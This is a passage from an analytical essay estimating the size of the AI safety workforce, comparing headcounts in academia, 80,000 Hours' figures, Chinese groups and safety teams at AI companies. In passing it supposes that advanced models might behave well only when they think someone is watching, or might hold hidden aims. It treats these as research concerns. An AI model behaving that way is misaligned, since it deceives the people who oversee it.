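The two sides also disagreed about supervision. Leech thought universities had more of the senior people whom the dedicated community lacked. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a later post, similarly argues that universities provide mentoring, that publishing papers provides the tight feedback researchers need, and that independent research should be the exception. Buck had the impression that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. Such advisers can still teach students to run sound experiments, so the value of their supervision depends on how far general research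 skills transfer to alignment. Leech had assumed they transfer fairly well, and agreed that the two sides might also disagree about this.

Benjamin Todd accepted Leech's central point but noted that it applies to most problems. For example, much biomedical research helps with ageing without being aimed at it. If every cause receives the same proportion of indirect help, counting that help doesn't change how the causes rank. Another commenter compared Leech's argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because so many academics study animals. Leech replied that the absolute amount of work still matters, because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them. He didn't think his result changed the priority of AI safety, since the field was still extremely small compared with investment in capabilities.

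### How the weight changes the sector shares

Leech and Buck could report different totals from the same headcounts because they weight people differently. Counting from a list of safety organisations gives everyone on it a weight of one and everyone else zero. Leech gives relevant adjacent work a weight of 0.2, and Buck's 70% implies about 0.027 in the worked example. The weight also affects how much of the field appears to be at universities. The table below combines the illustrative 585 with Leech's 37 full-time researchers, a third of them at universities, and treats all the outside work as academic.

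| Weight on adjacent work | Dedicated researchers | Value of adjacent work | University share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in a list of organisations | 37 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.027, from Buck's 70% | 37 | 16 | 53% |
| 0.2, as in Leech's model | 37 | 117 | 84% |

The right weight for adjacent academics depends on the purpose of the count. A count of where safety researchers are employed should leave them out or list them separately. If the aim is to estimate how much useful research already exists, their work should get some weight, since zero is almost certainly too low. Even a good weighted total can mislead, as one commenter pointed out, if safety has several necessary parts and nobody is working on one of them. For example, a thousand academics working on robustness would not make up for having nobody on alignment.

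Leech later said of his own post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and asked for someone to replace the headcount with a measure of productivity on the real problem. The argument is stronger than the numbers. It shows that only a very small fraction of academic AI research would need to be useful to safety to match the dedicated community of 2020, but the model can't show whether that much was useful.

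### Lists of academic researchers and groups

Listing the academics who work on safety avoids the four percentages, but somebody has to decide who belongs on the list. In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy ranked his top ten universities for AI safety, starting with Oxford, Berkeley and Cambridge. His criteria included the number of scholars working in the area full time, publications and search results, but he described the ranking as his own biased opinion. He left out the University of Louisville, where he worked.

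The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists 64 faculty members in its *AI Existential Safety Community* directory. Carnegie Mellon and Oxford have four each, and Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto three each. Professors apply to join, and membership gives them access to funding for students and postdocs who work on existential safety. This will attract people who want the money and miss those who have enough or dislike the "existential safety" label. The 64 include a visiting professor of law and a professor of ethics, law and AI, so not all of them are technical researchers.

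Faculty lists also leave out most of the people who do the research. If each of the 64 faculty had four students or postdocs working on safety, which is only a guess, the faculty and their groups would total 320 people. That is more than half of McAleese's worldwide total of 604 technical FTEs, although his count would already include some of these people through groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

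The Stanford Center for AI Safety shows how hard it is to decide whom to count. Leech used it as his example of adjacent work because it covered many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. The affiliated faculty on Stanford's *Our People* page include an aeronautics professor, a professor of management science and an emeritus professor of information and history. The Future of Life Institute's directory lists one person from Stanford. Counting every affiliate would include people who mostly work on other things, while the directory probably misses some whose work is relevant.

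The label has also put some academics off. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who compares academics' suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. According to the same article, safety research is gaining ground in ordinary computer science departments, where it is, in Saphra's words, a "super, super hot topic". *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicts that academic-style safety research will become less neglected as a result. If these researchers work on safety without joining the field's organisations, a count based on those organisations' staff will miss more people each year and understate universities' share of the field.

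### Academic groups in China

The best-documented lists of academic groups cover China and are based on publications instead of self-description. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety there, collected papers on the safety of frontier models with substantial Chinese authorship. It counted a group as a key group if at least one member was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the research, on three or more of these papers.

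Concordia AI listed 11 Chinese groups in May 2024, most of them at universities. The others included the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and teams at ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. Concordia AI had listed 13 groups in October 2023, but it then tightened its criteria, which removed five. It also merged two groups at Tsinghua University and added four new ones. The list became shorter even though, according to the same data, more Chinese groups were taking an interest in safety.

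In its next count, in July 2026, Concordia AI found 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Universities have 71% of the groups, but not necessarily 71% of the researchers, because a large company team counts the same as a professor with three students. The rise from 11 to 28 groups is also a poor measure of growth in staff, because if Concordia AI kept its three-paper rule, a group could have qualified simply by publishing more.

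China's high university share may partly reflect a lack of alternatives. The writer Nick Corvino, cited by EconoTimes, argues that China has little philanthropy for independent safety researchers and few established full-time jobs for them. In the United States and Britain, grants support many of the nonprofits in McAleese's table. Researchers in China who would otherwise work at such nonprofits may therefore have to find university posts, so a worldwide count that misses China will tend to understate the university share.

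Estimating how many people work in these groups requires another guess. The only Chinese group in McAleese's 2025 table, at Peking University, had 10 FTEs. If the 20 university groups averaged the same, they would have 200, a third of his worldwide total. Some of those people would not count as safety researchers under a narrow definition, since the papers Concordia AI collected for its 2024 report included work on watermarking and deepfake detection. But the report focused on frontier models, so it excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller ones, including much of the research on interpretability.

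## How 80,000 Hours combined three estimates

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated the size of the field by averaging three figures, one from a database of people, one adapted from Leech's model of academia and one based on McAleese's list of organisations. The organisation adopted his answer on 19 December 2022, and he explained it a month later in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). He estimated that there were around 400 people in the field worldwide, and thought there was a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000. About three quarters of them worked on technical safety research and the rest on strategy, governance and advocacy.

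### Whom the estimate includes

Hilton set out to count FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI. He included researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety or on strategy and governance, and counted only the time they spent on existential risk. He left out:

- people who were still training for a career in the field
- machine learning engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but had another main purpose
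- people whose work might reduce existential risk only indirectly, which excludes much of the wider research on AI safety and AI ethics

These rules are strict. When a reader asked in August 2022 why an earlier version of the estimate was so low, Hilton replied that he would not count his own time writing about AI risk for 80,000 Hours. He was unsure whether to count a safety organisation's operations team, but thought such ambiguities mattered much less than errors in the data.

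Excluding trainees, as Hilton did, makes more difference now than it did in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 2026, cites an estimate by the training organisations Constellation and Kairos that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026. If each fellowship lasted three months, the fellows would add up to 500 FTEs, which is more than Hilton's total for the whole field in 2022.

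### The three inputs

The first input was AI Watch, a database that Issa Rice began building in October 2017. Rice had no firm criteria for inclusion. He mostly looked for people with public output on AI safety, from academic papers to substantive blog comments, but he also added office managers at safety organisations. At companies trying to build AGI, he added only the safety staff if he could identify them, and everyone if he couldn't. He acknowledged that the database lacked many individual researchers, interns and former employees, and many of the dates when people started or left their jobs.

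For each organisation in the database, Hilton looked at the number of researchers, the number of staff ever listed and the number listed for 2022, then judged how many FTEs worked directly on existential risk. The missing dates could make this number too high, since someone who left in 2020 may look like a current employee. It could also be too low if organisations were missing. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post had recently checked AI Watch and could not find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center or Apart Research, all of which did technical safety work.

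For the second input, Hilton adjusted Leech's figure for the relevant share of academic computer science to fit his own narrower criteria. He then added an estimate for academics in other subjects and divided Leech's safety organisations into technical and governance groups. The third input was McAleese's 2022 list with a few changes to the categories. Its totals stayed close to McAleese's own 277 and 86.

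| Input | Technical FTEs, mean (90% interval) | Governance FTEs, mean (90% interval) | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 56% |
| Adapted Leech model | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 85% |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 77% |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 74% |

AI Watch and McAleese's list give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but this is partly a coincidence. AI Watch lists nearly twice as many governance staff and about a quarter fewer technical researchers. The claim that three quarters of the field is technical is therefore based on averaging estimates that range from just over half to 85%.

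### Averaging numbers that differ by multiples

Hilton combined the inputs with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

Governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which 80,000 Hours rounded to around 400.

An ordinary average of the technical figures would be 348. The geometric mean is a better choice because the inputs differ by multiples. People guessing the size of a poorly documented field are about as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, and a geometric mean treats those two errors as equal. It also limits the influence of one very large guess. If the adapted Leech model had produced 5,800 instead of 580, the ordinary average would have risen to about 2,090 and the geometric mean to about 670.

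The combined estimate gives each input the same weight, although Hilton was much less sure about the Leech model than about McAleese's list. The top of the Leech interval is 15 times the bottom, compared with 5 times for McAleese's. Weighting each input by the precision its interval implies would lower the technical figure from 312 to about 275. Leaving out the Leech model would lower it to 229, and the total for the field to about 340.

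One reason to leave Leech's estimate out of the average is that he built his model to measure indirect work, which Hilton's rules exclude. Hilton adjusted the percentages to allow for this, but the adapted model still gave more than twice as many technical researchers as either of the other inputs. The average doesn't show whether the excess came from academics whom the lists had missed or from indirect work that the model still counted.

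The three inputs aren't independent either. Leech consulted AI Watch, among other lists, in 2020, and all three inputs cover many of the same well-known organisations. Hilton also applied his own view of what counts as direct work to all three inputs. He said he hoped the mistakes would roughly cancel out, but mistakes that the inputs share won't cancel out.

The width of the interval depends on how correlated the errors are. If they were independent, the technical figure of 312 would have a 90% interval of roughly 170 to 580. If the inputs were always wrong in the same direction and to a similar degree, the interval would be roughly 110 to 890. Hilton's published range for the whole field, 200 to 1,000, spans a factor of five, about the same as McAleese's technical interval alone. That width seems reasonable, because Hilton meant the range to cover doubts about the definition as well as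 gaps in the data, and combining three overlapping sources should not justify much more confidence than the best one does.

### Why 300 became 400

Before 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours had put the field at about 300 people, two thirds of them in technical research. That estimate came from AI Watch alone and had a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. The new figure was a third higher, but 80,000 Hours described it as an improved estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

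Two thirds of the original 300 people, or 200, were technical researchers, and the AI Watch figure in the new version was still 196. The technical estimate rose to 312 because Hilton added two sources with higher figures. The governance estimate rose only from about 100 to 107.

The first estimate took Hilton three or four hours and the second about two days. He stopped there because he thought a field of 400 people was still very small, so further work wouldn't change anyone's decisions. That reasoning is fair for deciding whether AI safety is neglected at all. The correction matters more for comparing AI safety with other problems, since by McAleese's rule about neglectedness, raising the estimate from 300 to 400 lowers the estimated value of each new recruit by a quarter.

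### People in complementary roles

Hilton separately estimated how many people support this work without doing it directly. He calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022 at each organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, then averaged the ratios. Applying the average to the whole field gave a mean of 770 FTEs, which 80,000 Hours rounded to about 800. The 90% interval was 2 to 2,357.

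An interval that wide gives almost no information about the number of support staff. The low end probably results from Hilton's assumption that the ratio of researchers to staff followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Some of the high ratios it allows would leave these organisations with almost no support staff. Low ratios imply a very large number of support staff, which pulls up the mean.

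The figure of 800 implies about two support workers for every person doing direct work. Wiblin observed in 2017 that around half the staff of a research organisation do jobs other than research, which would give only about 400 support workers. The estimate also doesn't cover everyone 80,000 Hours had in mind. Its 2022 profile of AI risk listed journalism and "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) among the complementary roles, and many people in those roles work for employers that would never appear in AI Watch.

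### Researchers doing the same work for other reasons

A commenter on Hilton's post objected to counting people who work "directly" on existential risk, arguing that the count leaves out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people it includes. The commenter also thought it encouraged an "us-vs-them" attitude and could put off AI researchers who were becoming worried about the risks on their own. It seemed premature to the commenter to treat one community's choices as the work that counts, because there was little agreement about which research would reduce existential risk most.

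The AI Impacts survey had the same difficulty in 2017, when it classified projects by intention. For example, two researchers might publish very similar papers on how language models represent facts. One works for a nonprofit set up to prevent human extinction, and the other works at a university and is only curious. Hilton's rules would clearly include the first researcher and probably exclude the second.

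When Hilton went through AI Watch in 2022, he asked whether each organisation's research agenda seemed to be specifically about AI safety, so he wasn't sorting people purely by motive. An agenda is a reasonable guide to what someone will work on next. A university researcher who loses interest in language models may move to a project unrelated to safety, while a nonprofit with a safety agenda will probably stay with the problem. A count of direct workers is therefore useful for estimating how many people are committed to AI safety.

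The objection is much stronger when people use the count to show how neglected the problem is. Buck argued for heavily discounting research with other aims, but there is no reason to discount research that is the same. It is uncertain how often the research is the same, and the commenter gave no estimate. The commenter proposed working out which kinds of research are especially useful against existential risk and building agreement on that beyond the existing community. A count based on that agreement could include both researchers in the example.

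### From 400 to "a few thousand"

*New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, October 2025) announced that a new article, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, had replaced the 2022 profile that contained Hilton's estimate. The new article cites a total of 1,100 technical and non-technical staff from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. 80,000 Hours thinks that even this may be an undercount, because it covers only self-described AI safety organisations. It estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks.

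This figure covers more kinds of work than Hilton's. He counted FTEs working directly on existential risk, while the new figure counts people working on "major AI risks", and 80,000 Hours notes that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, also gives a few thousand, but for people focusing on the most important risks from AGI. The challenges it describes include small groups using AI to seize power, AI-assisted bioweapons, wars between great powers and the welfare of digital beings. Few of the people working on those would be technical safety researchers.

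80,000 Hours hasn't publicly explained how it reached "a few thousand". It gives no list of organisations, no interval and no split between technical and other work, so readers can't check the figure as they checked McAleese's table. In September 2026, the February article still included the figure without further explanation.

The new profile also gives the organisation's 2022 estimate as about 300, which it had corrected to 400 in December 2022. Growth to 1,100 in three years would be 54% a year from 300, or 40% from 400. Both rates come from comparing Hilton's strict count with McAleese's looser one, so some of the apparent growth is due to the change in definition.

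*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, gives a different number, saying that probably around 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control, where control means limiting the damage a model could do if it were misaligned. According to a note, this figure is based on McAleese's total of 1,100, but 500 of those people do non-technical work. That leaves at most about 600 technical researchers, some of whom work on subjects other than alignment and control, such as preventing misuse.

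Some evidence suggests that the true total is well above 1,100. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time AI safety roles. They would make up about 90% of a field of 1,100, which is hard to believe, but about a third of a field of 3,000. However, BlueDot may count a wide range of jobs in policy, communications and training as AI safety roles, so the figure is better evidence that the field is large when defined broadly than that it includes thousands of technical researchers.

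Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a rough figure for misalignment alone in reply to a reader of his newsletter. He was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, but that these were unpublished. His answer makes 20,000 people unlikely but doesn't help to choose between 1,500 and 5,000.

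80,000 Hours uses "a few thousand" mainly to argue that the problem is still neglected. It compares the number of people who work on AI risks with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. That figure includes all of the charity's staff. A closer comparison would be between McAleese's 600 technical researchers and the charity's scientists, who number more than 1,000 by its own count. AI safety still looks small, but if the charity has only slightly more than 1,000 scientists, that is less than twice as many as McAleese's 600.

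A field can be smaller than another without being too small. A reader of the 80,000 Hours estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the 400 people estimated for 2022 should become 500 or 500,000. Another commenter suggested a minimum of a few thousand FTEs, based on what it took to solve similar problems in the past. The current 80,000 Hours count doesn't show that the field has reached that minimum, because it includes people working on a much longer list of problems, while the commenter meant FTEs working directly on existential risk.

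If "a few thousand" means about 3,000 people, McAleese's estimate of 1,100 covers little more than a third of them. Most of the others would work at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, such as university departments, government agencies and large AI companies. The sector shares in McAleese's table could then be badly wrong for the field as a whole, even if every number in the table were correct.

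## Counting safety researchers inside AI companies

Outsiders know little about how many safety researchers the large AI companies employ, and the published guesses differ widely. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 15 full-time equivalents. A newspaper columnist who made her own count in March 2026 seems to have found about 200. Small nonprofits often list their whole staff on one web page, but frontier developers have thousands of employees, rarely say how many work on safety, and keep rearranging their teams. Many of their engineers also do work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

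### The rival figures

The higher figure for OpenAI appears to come from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which gives what she called "a rough estimate" of staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000.

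Mentat also gives figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If both come from Olson's count, that leaves about 170 people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The breakdown is second-hand, and Mentat says the counting method is undisclosed. It also notes that the count doesn't define "safety role", and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. McAleese's figures are also guesses, but he has explained what he was trying to count.

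*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates only upper limits for the share of each company's staff on safety teams: under 5% at Anthropic, under 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. It also names some of the people doing this work at each company. The reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

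| Company | McAleese, 2025 (FTEs) | Olson, March 2026, through Mentat | Arb Research's limit, as a share of staff | People Arb Research names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170, with Google DeepMind | under 5% | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 170, with Anthropic | under 3% | 29 |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | under 3% | 17 |
| Meta | 5 | not included | under 2% | 19 |
| xAI | no row | 2 or 3 | under 1% | 9, including an adviser |

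McAleese counts 85 safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, while Olson counts about 370. OpenAI accounts for roughly two thirds of the difference. The choice of source also changes which company looks most committed to safety. OpenAI has fewer than half as many safety researchers as Anthropic in McAleese's figures, but more than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined in Olson's.

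McAleese's figure of 15 safety researchers at OpenAI is almost certainly too low. Arb Research lists an alignment team there, six groups within the Safety Systems department, and a Preparedness team, which deals with dangerous capabilities. With 15 people, those eight groups would average fewer than two members each. A narrow definition of safety research might exclude some of the groups, but it would have to be very strict to reduce the count to 15.

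The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with Arb Research's limit. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on Olson's column, mentions OpenAI's plan to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, so it must have had a little over 4,000 in March. Three per cent of that is about 120 or 130 people, while 200 would be close to 5%. Arb Research may have set its limit too low, but it seems more likely that the 200 includes people whom Arb Research wouldn't call safety staff, because a columnist counting "safety" roles could easily have included policy and trust-and-safety jobs.

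The lists of names provide a weak check on the estimates for the other companies. Arb Research describes its lists, compiled from public sources, as "some names". Its list for Google DeepMind has 29, while McAleese estimated 30 FTEs there in total. A few of the 29 work mainly on governance or computer security, but a partial list still shouldn't come so close to the full number, which suggests that 30 is too low. The 19 names for Meta are less useful because they probably include students and outside co-authors who worked on a single paper.

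The 2022 estimates by McAleese and by Benaich and Hogarth were similarly far apart, so the counters probably disagree about which employees to include. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's worldwide total from 604 to about 890.

### Which of Anthropic's teams count

Anthropic is the best company to look at team by team, because Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there and names a lead for most of them, though it doesn't give their sizes. Deciding which definition of safety research each team fits takes some judgement, and the table shows one reasonable way to sort them.

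| Team | What it works on | Definition that would include it |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable Alignment | supervising models on work that people struggle to check | narrow |
| Alignment Evals | testing whether models behave as intended | narrow |
| Interpretability | finding out what goes on inside a model | narrow |
| Control | limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | narrow |
| Model Psychiatry | studying models' inner states and odd behaviour | narrow |
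| Alignment Stress-Testing | looking for failures in the company's own alignment methods | narrow |
| Alignment Mitigations | reducing misaligned behaviour | narrow |
| Frontier Red Team | testing for dangerous abilities, such as hacking | borderline |
| Safeguards | detecting and blocking misuse | borderline |
| Character | shaping the model's personality and values | borderline |
| Societal Impacts | studying how AI affects its users and society | broad |
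| Trust and Safety | enforcing the rules for customers | broad, though much of it isn't research |
| Model Welfare | asking whether models can themselves be harmed | probably neither |

Seven teams clearly fit the narrow definition. If McAleese's 40 FTEs cover only those seven, they have just under six people each.

The Safeguards team shows why some of the others are hard to classify. Its researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that defend against universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any subject. In the same week, one engineer could build a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, which may prevent a catastrophe, and another that blocks spam, which won't. A strict count would require knowing how that engineer's time is divided, and outsiders don't have that information.

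Whether to count the Character team's members as safety researchers depends on both their current work and a prediction about future models. Giving a chatbot a pleasant manner is product design, but if the values a model learns from the team's training still guide it when it is much more capable, the team is working on the central problem of alignment.

Other companies divide the work differently, so this sorting doesn't apply to them. Google DeepMind's Mitigations group bans accounts, trains models to refuse requests and makes them harder to jailbreak. Anthropic seems to split this work among several teams. xAI has two teams, Applied Safety and Model Evaluation, and Arb Research describes both as nominally focused on misuse. xAI would therefore have no safety teams in a count that excludes misuse and two in a count that includes it.

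### Routine alignment of models

The largest group of borderline staff may work on post-training teams rather than safety teams. Post-training is the further training that teaches a language model, which at first only continues text, to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse some requests. Arb Research calls the safety side of this work iterative alignment and describes it as nudging models by optimising their output. It estimates that the post-training teams at most companies have more than 500 FTEs working on iterative alignment "in some sense".

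Arb Research's figure of 500 is more than five times McAleese's figure for the four frontier developers in his table. It isn't divided among companies, Arb Research doesn't explain how it reached the number, and "in some sense" is a large qualification. Someone who trains a model to follow instructions more exactly is aligning it in some sense, but that training also sells subscriptions, so the company would pay for it even if nobody there had ever worried about catastrophic risk.

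Whether the 500 should count depends on how hard alignment will turn out to be. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind the approach, including that progress will be smooth, that making models capable is harder than aligning them, that models won't easily deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what its developers want will also teach it to avoid what they don't want. Anyone who accepts all of these should regard post-training staff as a large part of the safety workforce, while those who expect advanced models to behave well only when they think someone is watching will give that work much less weight.

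One compromise is to apply Leech's 80% discount for adjacent academic work, which would reduce the 500 FTEs to 100. That is still more than McAleese's figure of 90 for the four companies. Leech chose his discount for universities, so the right one here could easily be larger or smaller. But even after a heavy discount, a group this size would add noticeably to the total.

The 500 can't simply be added to Olson's 373 either, because some of the people she counted at OpenAI may do post-training, and Arb Research's estimate covers most of the industry rather than her four companies. With no overlap, the two would add up to about 870. If Arb Research's guess is about right, a broad total for companies is probably between 500 and 900.

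### Teams that move or merge

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under the same executive as research. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. OpenAI had now moved its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

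Such a merger can change the count of safety researchers even if no one's work changes. Counting everyone under the executive responsible for safety would now include researchers who don't work on safety. Counting only the Safety Systems department would exclude them but miss safety work done elsewhere in research. The department's own work is also mixed. According to Stan, Heidecke's work covered model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based reward systems, which score a model's answers against written rules during training. Work on these reward systems is close to routine post-training.

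Meta had already gone further. Arb Research describes Meta's safety work as "integrated into" capabilities research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a separate alignment group at FAIR, the company's older research laboratory. A count of separate safety teams would include only the FAIR group, which may be one reason why McAleese lists just five FTEs at a company with so many AI researchers.

Staff turnover can also move the narrow and broad counts in opposite directions. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people mainly focused on "AGI safety and preparedness" were being "increasingly marginalized" at the company. Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment, the team OpenAI set up in 2023 to work on controlling systems much more intelligent than people. If a company loses 15 people who do this kind of work and hires 40 to prevent misuse, its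 broad count rises by 25, and journalists could accurately report that it had expanded its safety staff even though its narrow count fell by 15.

Team membership isn't a reliable guide to what researchers do. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to. Job titles don't help much either, because companies advertise a lot of safety work under security engineering or product development titles. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead classifies the publications of three of these companies, but the share of papers about safety isn't the same as the share of staff who work on it.

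### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Total staff numbers are easier to find than safety staff numbers, at least for a company that is about to sell shares. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its registration filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff grew by about 170% a year over that period.

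If Anthropic grew at a steady rate, it had about 2,000 employees in the autumn of 2025 and 2,500 by the end of the year. McAleese's 40 researchers would then have been about 2% of the staff. Arb Research's limit of 5% would mean at most 125 safety staff at the end of 2025. Both figures could be right if the seven narrow teams had about 40 people and the other six had up to 85. Neither figure comes from Anthropic, so both could be wrong.

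At the same rate of growth, Anthropic would have had about 3,100 employees in March 2026, when Olson made her count. Arb Research's limits of 5% for Anthropic and 3% for the rest of her 11,000 would allow about 390 people, or somewhat fewer with the lower limit for xAI. Her total of 373 is therefore about as high as the limits allow. The overall figure of 3.4% is believable on a broad definition, though the 200 for OpenAI looks too high by the same limits.

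A safety team can grow even as its share of the company's staff falls. Suppose Anthropic had 47 safety staff at the end of 2024, which would have been 5% of the company. It would have needed 265 by September 2026 to keep the same share. If the team had doubled to 94, its share would have dropped to 1.8%.

Much of the growth in AI companies' staff is outside research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the jobs that companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. One advertisement may lead to several hires or none, so the shares of new staff may differ. But if Anthropic hired 1,000 people in those proportions, 120 would be researchers. Even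 if a quarter of them worked on safety, they would be only 3% of the new employees.

Comparing safety researchers with capabilities researchers would leave out sales staff. But the companies don't publish how many capabilities researchers they employ, and post-training staff would again be hard to classify as either.

The percentages aren't comparable between companies either. Denain and Hutcheson note that Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own because Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini. OpenAI employs its own salespeople, so if the two companies had the same ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, Google DeepMind would show a higher percentage of safety researchers. xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data (labelling and writing training examples), which other companies tend to outsource. Such staff lower xAI's safety percentage, although with two or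 three safety people it would be tiny anyway.

Estimating the number of safety researchers from a company's budget is also unreliable. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing of 2 November, puts Anthropic's personnel costs for the third quarter at more than $1.7 billion, or over $322,000 per employee for three months. About $1.1 billion of that was stock compensation. The AI Impacts survey had assumed that an industry researcher cost $300,000 a year. Dividing a company's safety budget by that older figure would now overestimate the number of researchers by a factor of about four.

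### Work done by AI agents

Arb Research noted that its percentages were "Not counting the AIs". AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the research at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI as increasingly used to build its own next version. A headcount includes the people who direct this research but omits the work that agents add.

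Anthropic wants agents to do much more of the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's registration statement that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. According to the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company hopes eventually to run millions of copies of Claude at once, on open-ended tasks that can last for weeks. With that many agents, the difference between 40 and 125 human safety researchers might have little bearing on how much safety research gets done.

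The effect could be to raise or lower safety's share of the work. In a hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, safety makes up 10% of the research staff by headcount.

| Output per person, with help from agents | Safety research, in unaided researchers | Capabilities research, in unaided researchers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both groups | 100 × 3 = 300 | 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 10% |
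| Twice as high in capabilities | 100 × 3 = 300 | 900 × 6 = 5,400 | 5% |
| Twice as high in safety | 100 × 6 = 600 | 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 18% |

Agents may help capabilities research more than safety research, because they can try many variations on an experiment when a computer can score the result. A model's performance on a coding test is easy to score, but whether it has hidden aims is much harder to score, and conceptual work on alignment may not produce a score at all. But a lot of safety research consists of writing code and running experiments, which agents can also do. Arb Research lists an engineering group at Google DeepMind for automated alignment research, and a wider research programme, with funding from most of the industry, that uses existing models to help align later ones.

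The amount of computing power a company gives to safety will matter more as agents do more of the work. In the first half of 2026, according to Franzen, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on personnel. The computing figure includes the cost of serving customers, so only part of it goes to research. If safety teams had 5% of the personnel budget, the same number of safety researchers would get about 2% of the combined spending with 1% of the computing budget, and almost 9% with 10% of it.

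Anthropic has proposed that frontier developers measure how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. It has published a first set of these measurements of its own operations. The allocation of computing power is the closest of the three to a measure of safety effort, as long as companies report safety research separately.

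Headcounts will still be useful, because people have to check what the agents do. Anthropic warns investors, Franzen reports, that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. If so, the number of people who can judge safety research may limit progress more than the number of agents producing it. For example, a team of 40 with thousands of agents might produce far more results than it could check.

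Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the ones Anthropic has proposed. An outsider with that access could also make the first proper count of the safety staff. The evaluators would work inside Anthropic but remain employed by their own organisations, so a count by employer would put them in a different sector from the Anthropic staff they work alongside.

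## What surveys and publication records add

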